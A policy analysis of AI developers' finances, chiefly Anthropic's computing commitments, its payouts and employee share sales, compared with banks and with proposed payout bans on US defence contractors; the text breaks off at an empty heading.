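The lowest total comes from a confidential draft. In late September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That share was $413.7 billion, committed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the chip company Broadcom. The rest was a largely cancellable deal with Elon Musk's xAI and a supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD.

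The first public version of the prospectus left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reached $782–807 billion. That includes $125–150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031 and at least $20 billion of AMD hardware, neither of which has a fixed price. Without those, the named contracts come to $637 billion:

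| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161.2bn | Five years from delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5bn | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5bn | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110bn | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
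| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | 2033 | Only if Nscale misses targets or breaks the contract |
| Lambda | About $41.3bn | 2034 | $34.9bn of it, if Lambda fails to secure a building in time |

The SpaceXAI contract is the only one Anthropic can leave at will. The other six make up 81% of the $637 billion, or 76% excluding the part of the Lambda deal that depends on a building. The September draft's 80% figure therefore still holds for the contracts whose terms are known, even though the total has grown.

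In early November, Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. By the time of the listing the figure was $900.9 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) adds that another $150–175 billion of planned spending has no fixed dollar amount. The $900.9 billion is the best single number for the size of the commitments. It exceeds the named contracts by some $250 billion, partly because Anthropic has other deals that it did not describe in the first public version of its prospectus. We can't assume that 80% of those other deals are firm too.

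Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of roughly $117 billion a year between October 2027 and then. In October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in a month. Sales at that rate could cover the first year's payments, though not the company's other costs as well, and sales would have to keep growing to cover the later payments.

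### Why these promises matter more than book equity

When a company signs a contract to buy a service next year, its accounts generally show no liability until the supplier delivers. Leased equipment also appears on the balance sheet only once the company can use it. So on 30 June 2026, Anthropic's balance sheet included $131.7 billion of cash and investments but left out most of the payments it had promised to make. Delaware's surplus test would also leave out those payments.

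A promise to pay $100 billion for computing differs from a $100 billion debt because the company gets computing in return, so the effect on its finances depends on whether the computing is worth the price. Suppose a developer has $400 billion left to pay under firm contracts, and the market price of computing falls to 25% below the contract price. The developer is then committed to overpaying by $100 billion, and its accounts may not show that for years, much as Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio left out its losses on bonds.

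Multiyear computing contracts can also save money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic ran short of capacity and bought $5 billion of computing on short-term deals. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that these deals cost significantly more than its multiyear contracts and were a main cause of that quarter's $567 million operating loss. A developer without commitments might be unable to serve its customers at all. But the contracts help when demand is high and the company is doing well anyway, and they drain its cash when demand falls.

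A restriction on payouts does not limit how much a company commits to spend on purchases. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments at about $314 billion, up from $55 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic took on the extra $259 billion while planning no dividends, so a supervisor who monitored only payouts would have missed the increase.

Amazon and Google are both suppliers to Anthropic and shareholders in it. After the listing, Amazon held 14.7% of the shares and Google 13.7%, and Anthropic has promised to pay each of them at least $110 billion as a supplier. Any overpayment would be a disguised payout. An official enforcing a payout restriction would need to judge whether the price of a ten-year computing contract was fair, which is much harder than noticing a dividend.

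Suppliers also lend to Anthropic. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay some of its lease bills by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), the notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. The arrangement lets Anthropic save cash in a bad year, but it becomes more expensive if revenue falls short.

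### How fast chips lose value

A house that secures a bank loan usually keeps much of its value for decades, but an AI chip may be worth little after five years, even if it still runs perfectly. Newer chips do far more work for the same electricity.

Nobody knows exactly how long a server's useful life is, and the companies that own the most servers disagree. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years at about the same time. The choice has a large effect on profits. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost evenly over six years, it records an expense of $10 billion a year. If the chips are obsolete after three years, the expense should be $20 billion a year, and the company has been overstating its equity by an additional $10 billion each year.

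Anthropic rents or leases most of its chips, so their resale value is mainly the owner's concern. But a long fixed-price contract passes much of the risk to the customer. If chips twice as good arrive in the third year of a five-year lease, Anthropic still has to pay for the old ones.

One Broadcom deal shows how little lenders want to depend on resale values. A group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the financiers would lose the other $11 billion.

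The equipment would probably sell for a low price in that situation. The chips are Google's TPUs, which an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA considers harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic is also most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, and other owners would then be selling chips too.

A developer's most important asset, its trained models, hardly appears in its accounts, because American accounting rules generally treat research spending as an immediate cost. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. The models may be very valuable, but a rival can make them outdated within months. And if a developer failed after a serious accident, a government might not want its model sold to the highest bidder to pay creditors.

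### The two companies side by side

| | JPMorgan Chase | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of funds | Deposits, about $2.6tn | Investors, $141.1bn by June 2026 and about $117.6bn at the listing |
| Main assets | Loans, about $1.5tn, along with cash and securities | Cash and short-term investments; models that its accounts mostly leave out |
| Debt | Deposits, bonds and short-term borrowing | Convertible notes and leases |
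| Fixed obligations | Mostly on the balance sheet as debts | $900.9bn of purchase commitments and leases, mostly not yet on the balance sheet |
| What can fail suddenly | Depositors' willingness to leave their money | Revenue, or investors' willingness to buy more shares |
| Who gets hurt | Depositors, the deposit insurer, borrowers | Suppliers and lenders, and anyone the models harm |

The difference in the last row matters most to a regulator. A bank mainly endangers people who have a financial link to it, whereas a catastrophic AI incident could harm people who have never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such an incident could do so much harm that the company could not get insurance for it.

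Anthropic's shareholders have a great deal to lose. At the listing price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar rights, which is six times its cash. In Shavell's terms, a company with that much at stake has a strong reason to take care. It could also pay victims by selling new shares, as long as investors still wanted them. But most of the $1.5 trillion reflects expected future profits, and a disaster caused by Claude might destroy those expectations within days, though the company would still have its cash.

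### The same loss and the same halt in revenue

Consider an invented bank and an invented developer, each with $8 billion of equity and revenue of $400 million a month.

The bank has $100 billion of assets and $92 billion of debts, mostly deposits. It spends $320 million a month on interest, staff and buildings. The developer has $8 billion in cash, $2 billion of equipment and $2 billion of debts. It spends $100 million a month on staff and $500 million on computing, under a contract it cannot cancel for five years. The contract commits it to $30 billion of spending, none of which appears on its balance sheet. In a normal month the developer spends $200 million more than it earns.

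Now suppose each company loses $4 billion, the bank on bad loans and the developer in a legal settlement. Each has $4 billion of equity left. For the bank, that is 4.2% of its assets, and depositors above the insurance limit have a good reason to withdraw their money. If they do, the bank may have to sell loans cheaply, and a further 4% fall in the value of its assets would nearly wipe out its equity. The developer still has equity equal to two-thirds of its assets, and it has no depositors who could withdraw money. It has 20 months of cash instead of 40, which is uncomfortable but leaves time to raise more.

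In another scenario, the bank and the developer both lose all revenue for a year. The bank's borrowers get a payment holiday, and a regulator orders the developer to withdraw its model.

| | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Equity at the start | $8bn (8% of assets) | $8bn (80% of assets) |
| After a $4bn loss | $4bn (4.2%) | $4bn (67%) |
| After a year without revenue | $4.2bn (4.3%) | $0.8bn (29%) |
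| Still to pay for computing after that year | Nothing | $24bn |

The bank loses $3.8 billion over the year, about as much as it lost on the bad loans. This badly weakens it, but if its borrowers can repay, it can borrow against their loans, from the central bank if necessary. The developer loses $7.2 billion. Its equity is still 29% of its assets, far higher than any large bank's ratio, but its remaining $800 million of cash will last only about 40 days.

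A ratio of equity to assets therefore ranks the two companies the wrong way round after the halt. A more useful measure for the developer is how long its cash would last:

months of cover = cash ÷ (fixed payments per month − revenue that would continue)

The developer starts with $8 billion, which at $600 million a month would last about 13 months in a complete halt. A $3 billion dividend would cut that to about eight months. Doubling its computing contract instead would cut it to about seven, even though shareholders would receive nothing.

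The commitments also reduce what victims can recover. Suppose the developer fails at the end of its year without revenue, with $2.8 billion of assets. It owes $4 billion to people its model injured and $2 billion to its lenders. Its computing supplier resells the capacity at three-quarters of the old price and claims the $6 billion it loses on the promised $24 billion. If all the claims rank equally, $2.8 billion has to cover $12 billion, and the victims get 23 cents on the dollar. Without the supplier's claim, they would get 47 cents.

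### Cash, commitments and the ability to pause

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the first and largest stage of training moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic planned to use the time to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they act in line with human values and intentions. It moved more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

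Six weeks' share of the computing commitments due in the year from October 2026 is about $8.2 billion, or about 3% of Anthropic's cash after the listing. The delay would cost that much in computing if every machine stood idle, but the true cost must be far lower. Only one training project stopped, and UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that research continued on a smaller scale. Anthropic also trains models and serves customers on the same pool of machines, and it has had more demand than it could serve, so the freed capacity could replace some of the expensive short-term computing it has been buying.

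A training delay also leaves existing products on sale. If Anthropic had to withdraw Claude for six weeks, it would lose about $9.3 billion of revenue at October's rate and still have to pay most of its bills. Even with no revenue, $250 billion would cover the commitments for about two and a half years from October 2026, not counting staff and other costs. Ending the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, would make the money last longer.

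Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for a few months. The greater deterrent is the risk of falling behind competitors. The prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to remain competitive, and Amodei notes that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus in October that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The November delay is only modest evidence against that conclusion, since six weeks is short and Amodei wants legislation that would also bind his competitors.

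The listing does not fully explain the delay. OpenAI had not listed and its losses were deepening, but it still halted the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September over safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with enough money can afford to pause, but it will do so only if its managers want to or a government requires it.

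The commitments will make a longer or later pause harder to sustain. Anthropic owes an average of about $5.9 billion a month in the year from October 2026, and nearly $10 billion a month after that until the end of 2030. If revenue has not kept up, its managers will have a strong reason to release the next model on time, whatever the safety team has found. At the later rate, each $10 billion paid to shareholders would shorten the pause Anthropic could afford by about a month. A new firm commitment could also shorten the pause, and would raise the monthly cost of waiting.

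## Where money leaves AI companies now: dividends, buybacks and employee share sales

Anthropic pays its shareholders nothing, but some of its largest rivals and backers make large payouts. Alphabet owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta trains the Muse models, and Microsoft trains its own models and holds a large stake in OpenAI. In their 2024 financial years, these three companies paid shareholders about $144 billion through dividends and buybacks, and spent about $136 billion on data centres and other capital projects.

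Capital spending has since pulled far ahead, as the companies' filings and results show:

| Company and period | Buybacks | Dividends | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | $62.2bn | $7.4bn | $52.5bn |
| Alphabet, first half of 2025 | $28.3bn | $5.0bn | $39.6bn |
| Alphabet, first half of 2026 | None | $5.2bn | $80.6bn |
| Meta, 2024 | About $30bn | $5.1bn | $39.2bn |
| Meta, 2025 | $26.3bn | $5.3bn | $72.2bn |
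| Microsoft, year to June 2024 | $17.3bn | $21.8bn | $44.5bn |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $18.4bn | $24.1bn | $64.6bn |

Meta's capital spending includes repayments on finance leases. Microsoft's buybacks include several billion dollars of shares that it withheld from employees to cover their taxes, whereas Alphabet reports such withholding separately.

### Which companies stopped buying their own shares

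Alphabet made the sharpest change. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), its capital spending rose by $41 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its buybacks fell from $28.3 billion to zero. It also started selling shares, raising $30.5 billion from ordinary shares and $19.1 billion from preferred shares that will later convert into ordinary ones. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $12.4 billion of share sales in the third quarter and still no buybacks. Alphabet raised about $62 billion from shareholders in those nine months, almost exactly what it spent on buybacks in 2024.

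Alphabet wasn't running out of money when it stopped. Its cash rose from $30.7 billion to $55.9 billion in the first half of 2026, even after it spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets. But in the third quarter, its capital spending reached $51.4 billion, which was $9.1 billion more than the cash from its operations. Alphabet still plans to spend $195–205 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). The cost of data centres is the best explanation for the halt, although nobody can prove from a company's accounts what a particular dollar paid for.

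Alphabet has kept its dividend. RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) gives the next payment as 22 cents a share on 14 December. The total is about $2.7 billion, as much as Alphabet spends on capital projects in five days.

The new preferred shares complicate any ban on dividends. They pay 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion. If a ban covered them, investors would hesitate to buy such shares, and the company would find it harder to raise equity. A regulator who wants the company to have more equity to absorb losses should probably exempt them.

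Meta's position is less clear. It bought back $23.1 billion of shares in the first half of 2025. Meta (2025) reported another $3.2 billion for the third quarter, and the company reported none for the fourth. One quarter without buybacks is weak evidence that it has stopped, because Meta also bought nothing in the last quarter of 2024 and then resumed. But Meta (2026) expects capital spending of $130–145 billion in 2026, and cancelling all of 2025's buybacks and dividends would have paid for only about half of the increase over 2025.

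Microsoft's buybacks and dividends both rose in the year to June 2025, although its capital spending rose by 45%. In the last quarter of 2025 it returned $12.7 billion to shareholders, 32% more than a year earlier.

### Who pays when employees sell

The specialised developers have no such profits to distribute, but their employees have still sold billions of dollars of shares. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* notes that OpenAI held a $6.6 billion sale in 2025 at a $500 billion valuation. The buyers were investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital. SoftBank also funded a sale of about $1.5 billion in 2024.

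In February 2026, Anthropic also lined up $5–6 billion from outside investors to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least a year. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) reports a tender offer in April at $25.91 a share. The sellers included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

The co-founders sold shares again at the November listing. Mint reports that the seven planned to sell equal numbers, which works out to about $280 million each.

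In December 2025 the finance chief of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told employees that SpaceX and outside investors would together buy up to $2.56 billion of their shares. Only the part SpaceX paid for was a buyback. SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the shares its banks had an option to buy, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

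When employees sell shares to outside investors, as in Larkfield's outsider-funded tender offer, the company's cash and equity don't change, so a government that only wants to preserve money for victims has no reason to stop the sale. It does have a reason if it wants to limit private gain. An employee who has sold $5 million of shares keeps the money even if the company later causes a disaster and its shares become worthless, so that employee has less to lose from rushing out a model than a colleague who sold nothing. A ban that covers only payouts by the company would leave both employees free to sell.

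After a listing, employees can sell shares on the stock exchange and no longer need a tender offer. Their sales are first delayed by a lock-up, a contract in which shareholders agree not to sell for a set period. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's lock-up lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders, and up to 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Large exceptions let holders sell about 3.6 billion shares earlier, and let employees other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. Lock-ups are meant to protect the share price, but a government could also use them to delay private gains until a model had been in use for some time without serious harm.

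### Pay in shares, and the tax on it

Companies also transfer ownership by paying staff in shares. Alphabet recorded $14.7 billion of share-based pay in the first half of 2026. After June, Anthropic's board approved about 91 million share awards worth $5.8 billion, according to Protos. Granting shares takes no cash out of the company, but existing shareholders bear the cost because each will own a smaller part of the business.

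Cash can also leave the company later, when the employee receives the shares and owes tax on them. Suppose Larkfield gives an engineer 10,000 shares worth $5 each and she owes 40% in tax. Larkfield can withhold 4,000 of the shares and send $20,000 to the tax authority. It then has the same amount of cash and the same number of shares outstanding as if it had given her all 10,000 and bought 4,000 back.

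Alphabet's share-related tax withholding came to about $10.8 billion in the first half of 2026, twice what it paid in dividends. Its accounts show no buybacks in that period. A ban on buybacks that ignored withholding would therefore miss the larger of Alphabet's two main share-related outflows.

If Larkfield were listed, the engineer could still pay her tax after this gap was closed, because she could sell 4,000 shares on the market herself. Staff at an unlisted developer would need an exemption or an outside buyer. The bank rules are a partial precedent, since their sliding scale limits discretionary bonuses as well as dividends and buybacks.

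### Payments within a group and to suppliers

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI belongs to SpaceX, so a restriction could apply to the AI business alone or to the whole group. If it covered only the AI business, the parent could still extract money in many ways, such as borrowing from the subsidiary, charging it licence fees or raising the price of the computing it buys. For example, if an AI subsidiary earned $300 million a year and the law banned it from paying dividends, the parent could take the entire profit by charging it an extra $300 million a year for computing.

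Outsiders would struggle to see money moving between Alphabet's companies, because its published accounts leave out transactions between them, as group accounts normally do. American banking law addresses the same problem by generally capping a bank's loans to any one affiliate at 10% of the bank's capital and surplus, and by requiring market terms for most dealings between them. Market terms are harder to establish for specialised chips than for loans, but Alphabet now sells its chips to outside customers, so an official would have some prices to compare.

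A restriction on the whole group avoids these disputes, but it also stops shareholders from receiving profits from search advertising or rocket launches. Shareholders who bought Alphabet for its advertising business would reasonably ask why an AI rule should stop their dividend. The best answer is that Alphabet as a whole decides how much to spend on AI and how carefully to develop it.

Payments to a shareholder that is also a supplier are harder to classify. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which then owned about 27% of it. OpenAI also continued to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue. The revenue share behaves somewhat like a dividend because it grows with OpenAI's sales, but it was a contractual debt that OpenAI had to pay even when it was losing money. A rule limited to payments that owners receive as owners would probably not cover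 the cloud purchases or the revenue share.

The buyers in Anthropic's $26 billion private share sale were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic's contracts with Broadcom, Microsoft and Alphabet's Google alone are worth about $320 billion.

Such a shareholder could gain far more from an inflated contract than from a dividend. If 5% of Google's $114.5 billion contract were an overcharge, Google would gain $5.7 billion. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so Anthropic would have to pay about $42 billion in dividends for Google to receive the same amount. But Anthropic's other shareholders would bear 86% of the overcharge, which gives them a strong reason to object. A wholly owned subsidiary has no other shareholders to object, so a regulator should worry more about the prices it pays its parent.

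### Which companies a restriction would bind

An outright ban on payouts would cost Microsoft's shareholders the most. Based on its 2025 financial year, the company would have to hold back up to $42.5 billion a year, including the tax withholding. Alphabet's ordinary shareholders would lose about $11 billion a year in dividends. Meta's would lose a little over $5 billion, plus any buybacks the company would otherwise have made. Companies would probably spend much of the retained money on more data centres, so a ban could speed up the AI development that a government was trying to make safer.

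The same ban would not have stopped any of the OpenAI and Anthropic share sales described above, because outside investors paid for them. It would affect SpaceX if the company bought shares from its employees again.

Limits copied from banking would not restrict even Alphabet's payouts. Its equity was 69% of its assets in June 2026, well above any plausible capital buffer. Alphabet would also easily pass the income test for national banks, since it earned $174.8 billion in net income in the first half of 2026 and paid $5.2 billion in dividends. That income included $135.8 billion of gains on securities, much of which Alphabet had not turned into cash.

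Such a test would also treat a rise in Anthropic's share price in opposite ways at Anthropic and Alphabet. When Anthropic's shares rose, it recorded very large losses on its convertible notes, and those losses would have blocked a dividend. A higher share price also makes Google's stake in Anthropic more valuable, and any gain Alphabet records on that stake would increase the dividend Alphabet could pay.

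For now, only a ban or a requirement for prior approval would hold back much money, and nearly all of it would come from companies that can already pay large damages. Shareholders of developers that depend on investor funding would give up little by accepting a restriction today, but would have much more reason to oppose it after the first large buyback.

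## Defence contractors: payout bans as a condition of government contracts

A government that buys from a company can restrict that company's payouts through the contract, without passing a general law. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the Defense Department, which his administration calls the Department of War, to impose such restrictions on weapons suppliers that perform badly. In June a Senate committee approved a broader version that would cover every company selling to the department.

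### The order of 7 January 2026

In Executive Order 14372, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, Trump criticizes large contractors for falling behind on existing work while spending money on buybacks and "excessive dividends". The opening section states that they may not make payouts "in any way, shape, or form" until they deliver a better product on time and on budget. Later sections don't enforce that statement directly, but set up a procedure instead.

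From 6 February 2026 at the latest, the defence secretary had to identify suppliers of critical weapons, supplies and equipment with at least one of these faults:

- underperforming on their contracts
- not investing their own capital in necessary production capacity
- not giving US government contracts enough priority
- producing too slowly, in the secretary's judgement

The procedure covers a company only if it also bought back shares or made a "corporate distribution" while the problem lasted, so it does not cover a contractor that is years late but pays its shareholders nothing.

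The secretary sends the company a notice describing the fault. Where the law allows it, the company then has 15 days to submit a remediation plan approved by its board. If the plan is inadequate or the two sides can't agree, the secretary may use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand priority for its orders, or the remedies in procurement rules and existing contracts. None of these lets the secretary cancel a dividend directly. The secretary must also weigh the company's finances before acting, and consider withdrawing government support for its sales abroad.

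The terms for new contracts have a firmer legal footing because a company accepts them when it signs. Trump gave the secretary until 8 March to take steps to include three of these terms in every future contract and renewal. The first bans payouts while the contractor is underperforming, breaking its contract or showing one of the other faults. The second ties executives' bonuses to delivery and production instead of measures such as earnings per share, which buybacks can raise. The third lets the secretary cap executives' base salaries at current levels, plus inflation, after finding a fault.

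This payout restriction penalises non-compliance, but its weakness is that a missile maker can't calculate when its production speed becomes "insufficient". Banks, by contrast, can work out the capital ratio at which their dividends will shrink.

Trump also asked the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to consider denying identified contractors the protection of Rule 10b-18. This rule shields a company from some claims of manipulating its share price if its buybacks stay within limits on timing, price and volume. Without it, buybacks would be legally riskier but still lawful. Cato Institute's *Will Republicans Learn Anything from Tuesday?* points out that buybacks stayed roughly flat in real terms from 1983 to 1995, after the SEC introduced the rule in 1982. Removing the protection might therefore have only a small effect, although companies that have relied on it for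 decades could be more cautious without it.

### What has happened under it

On the day he signed the order, Trump publicly accused Raytheon, the missile-making business of RTX, of being the least responsive contractor, but this was not the formal notice that the order provides for. In July, the law firm Mayer Brown described the order for Mondaq and named no contractor that had received a notice or a penalty. The clearest sign that the order has had an effect is contractors' own decisions about payouts.

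According to KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*, the senators' staff reviewed earnings calls and found that four large contractors' total payouts were 36% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The timing is consistent with the order having caused the drop, since Trump signed it a week into the quarter, when boards could still change their plans.

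But a company chooses when to buy its shares, so a drop in payouts over one quarter may only be a delay. If a contractor normally pays $1 billion in dividends and $1 billion in buybacks each quarter, it can cut that quarter's total by 36% by postponing $720 million of buybacks. If it buys the shares in the summer instead, shareholders receive the same amount over the year.

The contractors also had other reasons to keep cash. Congress had recently authorised multi-year purchases of Patriot interceptors, Tomahawks and several other missiles, and a company that expects to build far more missiles needs money for factories with or without the order. The staff had no comparison group that could separate this from the effect of the order. A better test would compare the four companies over several quarters with similar manufacturers that sell little to the Pentagon.

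It would also look at what the companies did with the money. Trump wanted more weapons sooner, and cutting buybacks does not achieve that if the contractor leaves the cash in the bank.

### A ban for every contractor

The Senate committee's version is Section 815 of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation bill, the yearly legislation that sets defence policy. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text. From 15 June 2027, the section would bar the secretary from signing a contract to buy goods or services unless the contractor agreed in writing not to buy its own or any parent company's shares if they were listed on a national stock exchange, and not to pay dividends or make any other capital distribution on its own equity.

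Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, championed the section, which draws on a separate bill that she sponsored with the Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Lee. Mayer Brown (2026) calls it one of the most significant congressional interventions in decades in how defence contractors use their capital. The law firm Holland & Knight compares it with the order in an alert on Mondaq. The main differences are:

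| | Executive Order 14372 | Section 815 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | Contractors that the secretary finds at fault | Every company that signs a contract from 15 June 2027 |
| When payouts may go ahead | Unless the secretary finds a fault | Only with a waiver |
| Minimum contract size | None, though the order is aimed at major contractors | None |
| Executive pay | Bonuses tied to delivery; salaries can be capped | Not covered |
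| End date | None | 1 January 2031 |

With no dollar threshold, the ban would apply to a company that sold the army $50,000 of office chairs as well as to a submarine builder. Existing contracts would not trigger the ban, so a company could sign a long contract in May 2027 and keep paying dividends until it needed another.

The end date creates a further gap, because a contractor could let cash build up for three and a half years and pay it all out in 2031. The cash would protect the company against losses in the meantime, but it would do little for senators who want the money spent on factories.

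### The waiver

The waiver is a form of prior approval. The secretary could lift the ban for a contractor that agreed to a "qualifying defense investment" plan, which the secretary would also have to approve. Qualifying spending includes factories, shipyards and machine tools, training for defence manufacturing, stockpiles of critical materials, and applied research that directly supports defence programmes.

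Suppose a shipbuilder wants to pay $300 million in dividends in 2028 and offers to build a $200 million dry dock for navy work. The dock doesn't count toward earning the right to pay dividends if the government would reimburse its cost under a contract. Neither does spending on which the department bases advance payments. These exclusions are sensible, because otherwise a company could earn that right by spending the government's money.

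But the bill sets no minimum for the investment, either in dollars or as a share of the payouts, and it doesn't require the spending to be new. If the shipbuilder had already decided to build the dock, it could submit that dock as its plan and pay the same dividend as before.

The bill sets no deadline for the secretary to decide on a waiver request, so an unanswered request leaves the ban in place, as with the dividend test for national banks. In other respects the secretary would have more discretion than a bank supervisor, because the bill does not specify grounds for refusing a waiver or provide a right to a hearing. It requires an annual report to Congress listing every waiver and the reason for it, and the secretary must publish the report within 30 days. The report would expose favours to particular companies, but only after they had made the payouts.

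The defence secretary would also be the applicant's customer, and could hold back a waiver until the shipbuilder lowered its price. A bank supervisor has no contract to negotiate with the bank. Two other sections of the bill would limit this kind of pressure. Section 812 would forbid the department to use its power to exclude risky suppliers "as a negotiating tool", and Section 813 would stop it from signing certain missile contracts that let it direct a contractor's capital spending. Section 815 has no similar protection, and the department could use its waiver to reward the spending it prefers.

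If a contractor broke its promise or fell short of its investment plan, the department would notify it, and it would have 15 days to submit a remediation plan. Contracting officers could suspend payments, revoke the waiver for the whole company or one business segment, end progress payments (which cover costs while work is under way), or judge the company unfit for competitive contracts. These penalties are serious for a company that depends on defence work, but they also hurt the department if the company is the only supplier of a missile it needs.

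### The industry's objections and the sponsors' replies

Within days, the Aerospace Industries Association objected that the restrictions would discourage investment and make it harder to attract new companies (Jamison 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). In July it joined more than 40 other groups in signing Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association NDAA Section 815 Letter*. The signatories include groups representing hotels, car-rental companies and software makers, which shows how far beyond weapons the ban would reach.

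Their best objection concerns partnerships and similar businesses, which normally pay their profits to the owners each year. A ban might prevent an engineering partnership with one defence contract from paying its partners. Some employee-owned companies use dividends to repay the loans used to buy the employees' shares, and a ban could leave them unable to make those repayments. A dollar threshold would spare businesses with little defence work, and an exemption for owners' ordinary earnings would help the others.

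The letter's argument that buybacks help small investors is weaker. It cites a Chamber of Commerce study in which buybacks saved retail investors up to $4.2 billion over 17 years. That is about $3 a year for each of the 76 million US households that the letter counts as stock-market participants.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) argues that companies buy back shares with money left over after research and investment. Because directors owe duties to shareholders, it argues, a ban could drive companies out of defence work. The letter adds that shareholders reinvest what they receive, which can finance other businesses. It also argues that future governments could use contracts to control company decisions unrelated to defence. Toomey (2026), in *The defense bill provision that would leave our warfighters less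 safe*, also expects a ban to harm competition.

Warren and Lee reply that the order has already limited some buybacks and that Congress should put it into law. Warren and other supporters argue that buybacks take capital away from research and manufacturing. The bill addresses the complaint about investors through the waiver, which would let a contractor with an approved investment plan still pay them. The United Auto Workers led a group of unions that circulated a letter supporting the ban in October, according to the Cato Institute, which opposes the ban.

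Whether buybacks displace investment depends on why a contractor isn't building more. If it has firm orders but prefers to pay shareholders, a payout ban might lead it to build a new factory. If the government hasn't committed to buying the output, a new factory is a bad investment, and a ban won't change that. Long-term orders would directly address the lack of commitment, and the department has begun to place them for missiles.

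### The bill's fate

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 on 11 June. On 14 July, a vote to move towards debate in the full Senate failed 50–46, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own defence bill by 216 to 212 the same month (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House bill contains no payout restrictions, according to CHRO Association's *NDAA buyback fight moves to the Senate*. Representative Chris Deluzio had proposed a limit on buybacks alone, but the House never voted on it.

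Negotiators from the two chambers must therefore decide whether to keep Section 815. In July, Mayer Brown thought they might well narrow it, for example with a dollar threshold, rather than drop it. In November, Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reported a new appeal to leave it out. By then, Democrats had won control of both chambers from January 2027, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

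Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, told reporters in mid-November that Congress would settle the bill together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that Congress had still not agreed on the spending totals in early December. If this Congress ends in January without passing the bill, Section 815 lapses. Warren could then propose it again in the next Congress, with her own party in the majority.

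### Earlier conditions on public money

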